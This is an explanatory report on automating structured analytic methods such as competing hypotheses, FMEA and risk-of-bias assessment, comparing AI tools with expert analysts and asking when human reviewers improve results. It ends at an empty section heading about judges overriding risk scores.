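# Automated analytic tools: supporting or replacing human analysts

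## What is structured analytic judgement, and what would it mean to automate it?

Structured analytic judgement is expert judgement that follows a set procedure and leaves a record of its steps. Intelligence analysts use it to weigh rival explanations of a troop movement, engineers to list the ways a brake can fail, and medical researchers to decide how far to trust a clinical trial. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson wrote a standard textbook on its use in intelligence. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces extracts in which they describe thinking that is "externalized in a systematic and transparent manner". This means writing the reasoning down so that colleagues can examine and challenge it.

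Software can now do much of this work. Organisations that buy such a tool can use it to help the trained analyst who used to do the whole job, or to replace that analyst. Many choose something in between, where the tool does the analysis and a human reviewer checks it.

### Three methods

The best-known procedure in intelligence work is the analysis of competing hypotheses. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for internal use at the CIA, offered it as a remedy for a common habit. An analyst picks the answer that feels right, looks for evidence that fits, finds plenty and stops. Most of that evidence usually fits the other answers as well. The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the analyst eight steps instead:

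1. List the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and things that ought to have happened but did not.
3. Put both into a grid and mark how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and remove items that do not help to choose between them.
5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them.
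6. Check how far the ranking hangs on one or two items.
7. Report the likelihood of every hypothesis, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name future events that would show the judgement to be going wrong.

Engineers have a comparable method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. They go through a design component by component, writing down how each part could fail, what could cause the failure, and how it would affect first nearby parts and then the whole system. One row of a worksheet might record that a rubber seal in an aircraft's brakes could wear and let fluid leak from one channel to another, so that the left wheel loses its braking on landing and the aircraft drifts sideways on the runway. In many versions the engineer then scores the failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to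 decide which problems to tackle first.

The medical example comes from systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials. Before pooling them, reviewers have to judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method recommended by Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews. The method covers five sources of bias: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. For each source, the assessor answers factual-looking "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm turns every combination of answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Assessors should then verify the proposed judgement, and may override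 it if they give reasons.

### A worked matrix

In an invented case that illustrates the intelligence method, satellite photographs show no activity at a chemical plant abroad. The plant may have closed for maintenance (H1) or run out of raw materials (H2), or its owners may have moved production to a hidden site (H3). The analyst checks four pieces of evidence against each hypothesis, marking a plus where the evidence fits and a minus where it counts against the hypothesis.

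| Evidence | H1: maintenance | H2: shortage | H3: hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1. No steam from the chimneys for three weeks | + | + | + |
| E2. State media announced a planned overhaul | + | + | + |
| E3. Deliveries of raw materials continue | + | − | − |
| E4. Lorries took reactor vessels away at night | − | − | + |
| **Minuses** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The analyst fills in the grid a row at a time. The cold chimneys fit every hypothesis, so they have no "diagnostic" value, just as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. The announcement also gets three pluses, because a government hiding a shortage or a secret plant would announce an overhaul too. Then the analyst reads down the columns and counts the minuses, because almost any reasonable hypothesis can collect many pluses. The shortage has two minuses, more than maintenance and the hidden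 site, which tie.

A more trusting analyst would change one row, taking the announcement at face value and marking it as evidence against both H2 and H3. The count would then be one, three and two, and maintenance would lead. The two analysts differ only on whether this government puts out false announcements, and the grid shows that disagreement only through two symbols.

Heuer also allows analysts to use numbers instead of symbols. For each cell, the analyst estimates how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true. Under Bayes's rule, each item then multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its two probabilities. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds and gives the night-time lorries a probability of 0.5 if production has moved and 0.1 if the plant is under maintenance. The odds become 5 to 1 in favour of the hidden site. Continued deliveries, at 0.3 against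 0.9, reduce the odds to 5 to 3, and the announcement, at 0.6 against 0.9, reduces them to 10 to 9. The trusting analyst thinks the announcement much less likely if production has moved, say 0.1, and ends at 27 to 5 in favour of maintenance.

The multiplication assumes that the items of evidence are independent under any one hypothesis, but they may not be. A government with a hidden plant could have arranged both the announcement and the deliveries as part of one deception, and the analyst would then be wrong to count them as separate pieces of evidence. Critics of the technique complain that working through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from noticing such links.

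### Clerical work, inference and values

All three methods mix clerical work, inference and decisions about when to warn. Counting minuses and multiplying ratios are clerical tasks, because anyone who starts from the same entries should get the same answer. Deciding how much weight to give the announcement is inference, because it draws a conclusion that the evidence does not contain. Somebody must also decide how likely the hidden site has to be to justify warning a minister. Evidence alone cannot settle that threshold, because it depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do.

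| | Competing hypotheses | FMEA | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Drawing up the grid, counting minuses | Copying out the parts list, multiplying scores | Copying quotations from the trial report, running the algorithm |
| Inference | Thinking of hypotheses, marking cells | Working out how a part could fail and what would follow | Answering signalling questions |
| Values and thresholds | How likely is likely enough to report | How much risk is acceptable | How much bias is enough to matter |

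The boundaries are easy to miss on a form. In a risk-of-bias assessment, a trial report may give no information on whether the staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. Higgins and colleagues allow the assessor to answer "probably yes, it was concealed" if an experienced trials unit ran the study for a regulator. That answer relies on the assessor's knowledge of how such units behave. The FMEA score similarly involves a value judgement that is easy to miss. On ten-point scales, a failure with severity 9, probability 2 and detection 3 scores 54, and so does one with severity 3, probability 6 and detection 3. Ranking them equally means judging that a near-catastrophic failure deserves the same attention as a minor but more frequent one.

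Even clerical work may help analysts develop the judgement they need for later steps. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced defence analysts about a task each of them remembered well. Reading routine reports had taught the analysts what was normal in their field, which later helped them spot what was odd, choose what to pursue and notice what was missing. A tool that extracted names and places from the reports into a database would save hours of reading, but Hepenstal and colleagues argue that it could also leave analysts worse at every later step. The study did not test such a tool, and six interviews cannot show how large that loss would be. Still, the warning is a good reason to doubt that designers can automate the dull parts of the job without affecting the skilled parts.

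### Four stages, three arrangements

Automation can take over more or less of an analysis. The usual way to describe how much comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the chemical plant, a tool might collect the photographs, fill in the grid, pick the explanation to report, or send the warning. The paper adds that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

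The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda written for American intelligence agencies, compares an analyst's traditional tasks with those in an imagined "human–machine ecosystem". The system would recommend reading, help to form hypotheses and search all the available data for evidence for and against the leading ones. Once the analyst had selected a working hypothesis, the system would draft the report for the analyst to review. The analyst would still choose the hypothesis, but sorting evidence into "for" and "against" amounts to marking the cells of the matrix, so the system would do much of the central inference.

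A tool supports a decision when it supplies material or advice and an analyst forms the judgement and is responsible for it. The tool may gather, analyse and even recommend, as Cochrane's algorithm does, so long as a person judges the case. A tool replaces the analyst when its judgement takes effect without an analyst judging the case. A person may still take part in the fourth stage, as when a clerk posts a letter refusing someone a benefit, but the clerk is acting on the tool's judgement without making one.

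In de facto replacement, the tool is called decision support, but the human reviewer almost always accepts its output. The reviewer may have only two minutes per case, may have no information except what the tool provides, or may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output and overlook evidence against it. The reviewer's job description and signature can be the same as in real decision support.

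An auditor trying to tell the two apart would probably start with the override rate, but it is less informative than it looks. Suppose a tool gets 95 cases in 100 right. A perfect reviewer would override it five times and accept 95 per cent of its answers, while a reviewer who never opened a file would accept them all. A high acceptance rate may therefore reflect a good tool, an idle reviewer or both. The auditor needs to know what happened in the five wrong cases, which requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer that becomes known later and can be used to score the judgement.

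Fields that rely on structured judgement often have little ground truth. An engineer who redesigns a brake seal never learns whether the old one would have failed, and a hidden plant may never be found. For medical reviews, Higgins and colleagues explain how to prepare assessors' answers so that agreement can be calculated, but two assessors can agree and both be wrong.

### What a filled-in table shows

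These methods seem easy to automate because their numbered steps read much like a program specification. The grid has a fixed shape, each cell takes one of a few symbols, and organisations have files of finished examples that a tool could imitate. In the risk-of-bias method, the last step is already an algorithm, so a tool that could answer the signalling questions would complete the assessment. Automation also appeals because the work is tedious. A course text from Saylor Academy, an online education provider, calls one version of the hypothesis method onerous to learn and says automation has made structured tools easier to use and more common.

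The record is the easiest part for a tool to reproduce, though. Heuer describes the marks in the matrix as shorthand for the complex reasoning behind them, and warns the analyst: "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If the finished matrix contradicts the analyst's own view, Heuer advises finding the missing factor and adding it. This is sound advice for a careful analyst, but it also lets someone adjust a matrix until it agrees with a conclusion they already held. The matrix would look the same in both cases, and also if a tool had filled it in without anyone thinking about the announcement.

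This gap between the form and the thinking existed well before the software. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without the technique on a task with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, was mixed, and the researchers observed that it may increase inconsistency and error. One task is not enough to reject the technique, particularly when the analysts skipped parts of it. But the research organisation RAND found that the US intelligence community had made little effort to assess whether structured techniques were improving its analysis, so the agencies had little evidence of their own to weigh against this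 result.

Defenders of the techniques answer that the main point was always to make analysts' reasoning open to inspection, not to improve accuracy. Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University, makes this case in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He argues that a commander who can see the assumptions and the rejected alternatives can judge how solid an assessment is, and that colleagues can learn from it later. If he is right, automation needs more care than the accuracy figures alone would suggest, because a tool could give the correct answer and still produce a grid with no usable reasoning behind it. Gustafson concludes that AI should aid analysts rather than replace them, partly because he thinks it copes badly with ambiguity and deception. Better software could overcome that weakness, but the argument about inspection would still hold.

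Inspection depends on provenance, the record of which sources, tools and people produced each part of an analysis. The existing methods keep some of this record. Most of the analysts whom Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed preserved a trail back to the original reports, and the risk-of-bias form has a space for every source the assessors consulted. Heuer's matrix has no column for who made each mark, which mattered little when people made them all. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. It is hard to maintain without that column, because a reviewer who signs the matrix may have to explain a mark that no person considered.

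## How well do tools perform the analysis compared with experts?

People would worry less about judgments that no person has considered if tools made better judgments than analysts do. On some tasks, tools now match or beat experts. An AI model predicts the paths of hurricanes more accurately than the official forecasters, and the best automated forecasters are roughly level with the best human ones on questions about world events. Comparing tools with experts is much harder in hazard analysis and intelligence work, because researchers rarely have a correct answer to score either against.

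### Clinicians against formulas

Comparisons between experts and formulas predate AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. The predictions were about outcomes that could later be checked, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a patient would respond to treatment. The clinicians weighed the facts using their own judgment, while the formula gave each fact a fixed weight based on earlier cases. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one of the studies.

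Later research also favoured mechanical methods over clinicians. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in only 6 to 16 per cent. In 1996, Grove and Meehl had published a tally of 64 wins for the formula, 64 near-ties and 8 wins for the clinician. Extra information did not close the gap, and clinicians compared less well when they had interview material.

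These formulas did less of the analysis than today's tools do. People had usually chosen and recorded the facts, sometimes including a clinician's own ratings, and the formula only combined them. In the chemical-plant example, this would be like giving the formula a matrix that an analyst had already filled in. The formulas' weights also came from hundreds of earlier cases with known outcomes, and no agency has records of hundreds of hidden chemical plants. The old results are therefore good evidence that people combine facts badly, but much weaker evidence that a machine can replace the whole analysis.

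### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for the expert. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would disregard the formula, because it has no variable for broken legs.

The broken-leg objection is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Unlike most special circumstances that experts notice, a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the matter. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has reformed may be right, but it is hard to check and may predict very little. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and are wrong more often than right when they depart from it.

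Language models narrow the objection further. A formula with three variables cannot account for a fracture, but a tool that reads the professor's whole medical file can, if somebody recorded it. Experts still have an advantage when they know facts that are not in the file. An intelligence analyst may remember that a source lied ten years ago, and an engineer may know that mechanics at one airfield habitually skip a check. The objection therefore holds mainly where experts have reliable and nearly decisive knowledge that the tool's documents leave out.

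### Storms and forecasting questions

Hurricane forecasting is close to an ideal test because forecasters state where a storm will be in five days, and anyone can later measure how far off they were. In 2026, up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported these results in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), using figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The same model also came first in the Atlantic in 2025, with the official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

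The model and the official forecast were about equally accurate on storm strength in 2026. The best performer on strength was an older kind of tool, a program that blends several models and corrects their known biases as it goes. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which it equates with about a decade of progress in meteorology. The news agency AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the center ranks the model among its best tools. The human forecasters therefore had help from tools in making the official forecasts, and the model was still more accurate on track.

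Forecasting world events is closer to an intelligence analyst's job. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between its professional forecasters and automated forecasters (bots). Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

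The gap of 0.26 points does not prove that the two sides are equal. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about three points, so the true lead could plausibly be about six points in either direction. That range still excludes the leads of 2025. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot. The bots also varied greatly in quality. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points a question, so an organisation that bought an average bot would have done much worse than the headline result.

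The ForecastBench test compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. An earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 points and projected parity for November 2026. By July, sooner than projected, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

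One of two objections to the announcement came from Good Judgment, which argued in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared improving machines with human forecasts collected only once, in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus tournament avoids this problem by comparing people and bots directly each season, so its near-tie is more convincing.

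The other objection concerns the market questions, where entrants are given the current market price. Dominus (2026), a forum writer, recomputed the scores in August and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Forecasters may therefore rank well on these questions mainly by staying near the market price, which is useful but is not the same as working out an answer alone.

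### When experts supply the answers

Many analytic tasks have no measurable outcome, such as a storm's track, to check a tool against, so researchers usually ask experts for their answers and count how often the tool agrees. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for judgements of AI safety research in *TASTE*. They had a language model write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each set independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. A model then had to pick the proposal that the experts preferred in each of the 92 remaining pairs.

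The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60 per cent of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on 77 per cent. Models that led on other tests, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

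The human figure of 77 per cent covers only pairs that the team selected because experts were confident and saw a clear difference, so it does not mean that researchers can generally tell good proposals from bad. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent. The models did poorly even on the selected pairs, but nobody has yet carried out the proposed research to find out which proposals were better.

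A tool scored on its agreement with experts also loses points when it is right and they are wrong. Suppose experts choose the better of two proposals 80 times in 100. A perfect tool would agree with them 80 times and appear to make 20 mistakes, while a tool that made all the same choices as the experts, including the errors, would score 100. A low score may mean that the tool is bad, or that it disagrees with the experts for good reasons.

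The results look very different when researchers can measure the outcome. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This does not contradict *TASTE*, because choosing the next experiment is a different skill from judging a written proposal, but it does count against concluding from *TASTE* that models lack research judgement.

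*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that selects trials for medical evidence reviews and extracts their data. The system found 96.7 per cent of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7 per cent for the usual pair of human reviewers, and extracted data with 93.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.7 per cent. Readers can check the extracted numbers against the trial reports.

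Tools did much worse at judging whether a trial is biased. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger et al., 2025) compared the model's judgements with published Cochrane judgements on 100 trials. Claude 2 gave the same overall rating as Cochrane in 41 per cent of them. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22. Claude 2 is long obsolete, but Claude 3 did not do substantially better.

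People hardly agree on this task either. Four raters applying the same Cochrane method had a kappa of 0.16 for the overall judgement in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2) showed low interrater reliability and challenges in its application* (Minozzi et al., 2020). The two studies used different trials and somewhat different statistics, so the figures do not show that Claude 2 matched a trained rater. They do suggest that no tool could agree closely with all the experts at once.

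Policy assessment falls between these extremes. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether an organisation's written policies cover 1,007 controls from a US government security standard. For each control, the tool finds the relevant passages and decides whether coverage is full, partial or absent. Measured against expert answers, its F1 score was 88.54 per cent at one organisation and 82.31 per cent at another. F1 combines the share of the tool's findings that are correct with the share of all correct findings that it makes. The fixed list of controls helps a great deal, since a reviewer can at least check that the tool has not skipped one. But the six-point difference between organisations means that buyers cannot assume the tool will do as well on their own documents. A score of this kind also would not show whether staff ignore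 a control that the policy fully covers.

### Hazard analysis and intelligence

Studies of hazard analysis have mostly measured how much of a model's output experts would accept, and the early figures were modest. Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions proposed by ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction. Qi and colleagues (2025) tested four leading models of the time on HAZOP, a method in which engineers ask what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried too much fluid, too little or none. Between 19% and 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) still drew on these results, and added industry reports that models can list many hazards but often generic ones. Newer models have replaced the ones that Qi and colleagues tested, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how well a tool bought now would perform.

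The measure is also less useful than it looks. An engineer can strike out an invalid scenario in a minute, but doing so does not add any that are missing. Siddique defines the quality of an analysis as the number of safety-critical issues it identifies divided by the number that exist. Nobody knows the second number until the product has been in use for years, and perhaps not even then.

Engineers can try to estimate how many hazards both a tool and an analyst have missed. If the tool finds 40 hazards and the analyst, working separately, finds 30, with 20 on both lists, a standard calculation (40 × 30 ÷ 20) puts the total at 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. But the calculation assumes that the analyst is no more likely to find a hazard if the tool has found it. If both tend to find mechanical failures and miss hazards caused by confused users, their lists will overlap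 heavily and the estimate will be too low.

Siddique argues that better measurement cannot fix this. The same unexpected movement of a robot's arm may be minor in a supervised factory, serious in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. Five experienced engineers would also draw five different diagrams of how one system could fail. Siddique concludes that tools lack the experience, sense of context and judgement that people gain by seeing how their predictions turn out. This conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment, and it also weakens the case for the experts, because engineers seldom get that feedback either.

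In intelligence work, whether a tool outperforms experts can depend on the test. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, mostly of language models that gather and analyse public information. In one study, GPT-4o answered 91.25 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24 per cent. Another study tested models on a realistic version of an analyst's work, in which they had to sort a stream of reports, research the important ones and write an assessment. None of the models described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would do better on both tests, but a high score on multiple-choice questions is not good evidence that a model can write an assessment.

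More than twenty studies in the review named invented facts, or "hallucinations", as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete intelligence system produced them. That study found a rate of 4 per cent, in favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The field has no common benchmark, so claims about different systems are hard to compare. Evidence on human analysts is also thin, as the small trial by Dhami and colleagues showed, so an agency currently has little measured evidence for choosing between a tool and its analysts.

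### Why some comparisons are easier than others

| Task | What settles the answer | Latest standing |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane tracks | Where the storm went | Tool ahead |
| Questions about world events | What happened | About level |
| Choosing AI experiments | Measured results | Tool ahead |
| Finding trials and extracting data | The trial reports | Tool ahead |
| Policy coverage | Expert labels for a fixed list | Tool agrees with most labels |
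| Bias in trials | Expert opinion | Weak agreement, among experts too |
| Safety proposals | Expert preference | Most models near chance |
| Hazard analysis | Accidents, often years later | Unclear |
| Intelligence assessment | Often nothing | Unclear |

Feedback on outcomes explains much of the pattern. Developers can train a weather model on decades of storms and correct it after every season. When outcomes aren't known, they have to train and test a tool on what experts wrote, including the experts' mistakes. Experts also learn from feedback, so its absence hurts them as well as the tools, and the lower rows shouldn't be read as wins for the expert.

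A tool's analysis is easier to evaluate when experts agree on the answers and the list of questions is complete. Two careful readers should find the same number of patients in a trial report, but whether a missing outcome makes the trial untrustworthy is partly a matter of judgement, and collecting more expert opinions may only reveal more disagreement. Hazard analysis has the further problem that nobody can list every question in advance, so an analysis could be correct in every row and still omit a fatal failure.

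Unlike hurricane forecasters, intelligence analysts also face opponents who try to deceive them. A government with a hidden plant, for example, may well announce an overhaul to mislead them. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested autonomous intelligence systems only in benign conditions, even though other studies had shown how an attacker could plant false material in the databases these systems rely on. Good scores on honest evidence are therefore a poor guide to how well a system would handle deception. Planted evidence fools human analysts too, so a fair comparison would test both on the same deception.

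### What an average hides

Even where the tool is more accurate, a buyer needs to know which cases it gets wrong. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 sites, of which 10 conceal a weapons plant. A tool that always returned "no plant" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless. An analyst who found nine of the ten but raised 200 false alarms would be right 98 per cent of the time. If missing a plant does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the tool's errors do as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, and the analyst's as much as 1,200.

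Forecasting scores have a similar weakness. When the true chance of an event is *p*, a forecaster who says *q* has an expected Brier penalty (*q* − *p*)² higher than one who says *p*. Putting a 5 per cent risk of war at 1 per cent therefore adds only 0.0016 points to the expected penalty on that question, a tenth of the lead superforecasters once held over machines. Yet that difference in risk could determine whether a minister evacuates an embassy.

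In 2025, a European AI model predicted hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's model, but vastly underestimated how strong the storms would become. Its strength forecasts were less accurate than one based on the historical average. Someone who had chosen the model for its track forecasts would have been badly misled about the strength of a dangerous storm. In August 2026, the developers introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three when they tested it on the previous season.

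When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Lowry explains that the center deliberately gives up a little accuracy for consistency, because people cannot plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours.

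Testing for rare errors takes far more cases than testing for average accuracy. If a hospital tries a tool on 30 patients with a dangerous condition and the tool misses none, the true miss rate could still be nearly one in ten at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a hundred, the hospital would need about 300 such patients and no misses. If the condition affects one patient in a thousand, finding 300 would mean screening about 300,000 people.

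## Does adding a human reviewer make the result better?

Organisations that cannot test a tool for every rare error often have a person check its output. A reviewer will correct some wrong answers but also overturn some right ones. In more than a hundred experiments, people using a tool did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the tool.

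### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose an analyst gets 70 cases in 100 right, a tool gets 85, and the analyst using the tool gets 80. This is augmentation, because the analyst does better with the tool than alone. Synergy would require the two together to do better than either one alone, which here means getting more than 85 right. A vendor could truthfully advertise a ten-point improvement, although the agency would get five more cases in 100 right by using the tool alone. Augmentation is the useful measure where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, but an agency that is free to use either one alone needs to know whether there is synergy.

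Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, people or AI (95 per cent confidence interval for the shortfall 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, that shortfall puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's scores.

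The average conceals a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
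| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone's explanation is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but this came from only 34 results and could be chance. Structured analysis involves both kinds of work, since thinking of hypotheses is creative and marking a cell in the matrix is a choice from a short list. A reviewer mostly checks the marked cells. In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is how most organisations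 set up review.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the combinations because it picks the better of the human and the AI after the results are in, while an organisation has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all of them tested AI systems that are now obsolete. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant that better AI was removing the loss.

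A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests otherwise. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments differed in many other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different company, found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30.

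### Reviewers who never learn the answer

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines all 74 papers in the 2024 review. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback.

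The human-AI combination did 0.12 better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback and 0.17 worse when they did not, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. One reading is that an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and that people need to see results before they can tell the difference.

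Berger and colleagues rightly call the evidence tentative. The gain of 0.30 is based on 24 results and could plausibly be zero, and no study tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. The finding is also less encouraging for structured analysis than for other work, because structured analysis so often lacks ground truth.

### When an override helps

For yes-or-no judgements, a reviewer's overrides improve the result only when more than half of them are correct, because each correct override adds one right answer and each incorrect one removes one. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the reviewer overrides 10 of its answers. If 4 of the overrides are correct, the other 6 replace right answers with wrong ones, and the number of right answers falls to 90 + 4 − 6 = 88. If 7 are correct, it rises to 90 + 7 − 3 = 94.

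A reviewer will find it hard to improve on a tool that is already good. Suppose the tool gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer who reversed the tool's answer in 10 cases picked at random would, on average, correct one error and spoil nine right answers, bringing the total down to 82. To improve the result, the reviewer has to find cases where the tool is more likely to be wrong than right.

The same reviewer can improve a mediocre tool and damage an excellent one. Take a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of a tool's errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its right answers:

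| In 10,000 cases | Tool 90% accurate | Tool 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before review | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Errors corrected | 600 | 60 |
| Right answers spoilt | 450 | 495 |
| **Right answers after review** | **9,150** | **9,465** |

The reviewer is no worse in the second column, but the second tool leaves far fewer errors to find. The reviewer breaks even when the share of errors they catch is 9 times the share of right answers they spoil with the first tool, and 99 times with the second. If an organisation upgrades its tool without changing its review process, a review that used to improve the results could easily start making them worse.

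The override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer improves the result either. With 10 overrides, the total correct in the first example could be anywhere from 80 to 100. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a wider range for a weaker tool. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their decisions could be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent correct.

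The rule of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If missing a weapons plant is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, a reviewer should raise the alarm against the tool's advice even if such overrides are right only one time in 500. The rule also needs adjusting when there are more than two possible answers. Replacing one wrong answer with another changes nothing, so the reviewer improves the result only if they correct more answers than they spoil.

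### Judges who overrode risk scores

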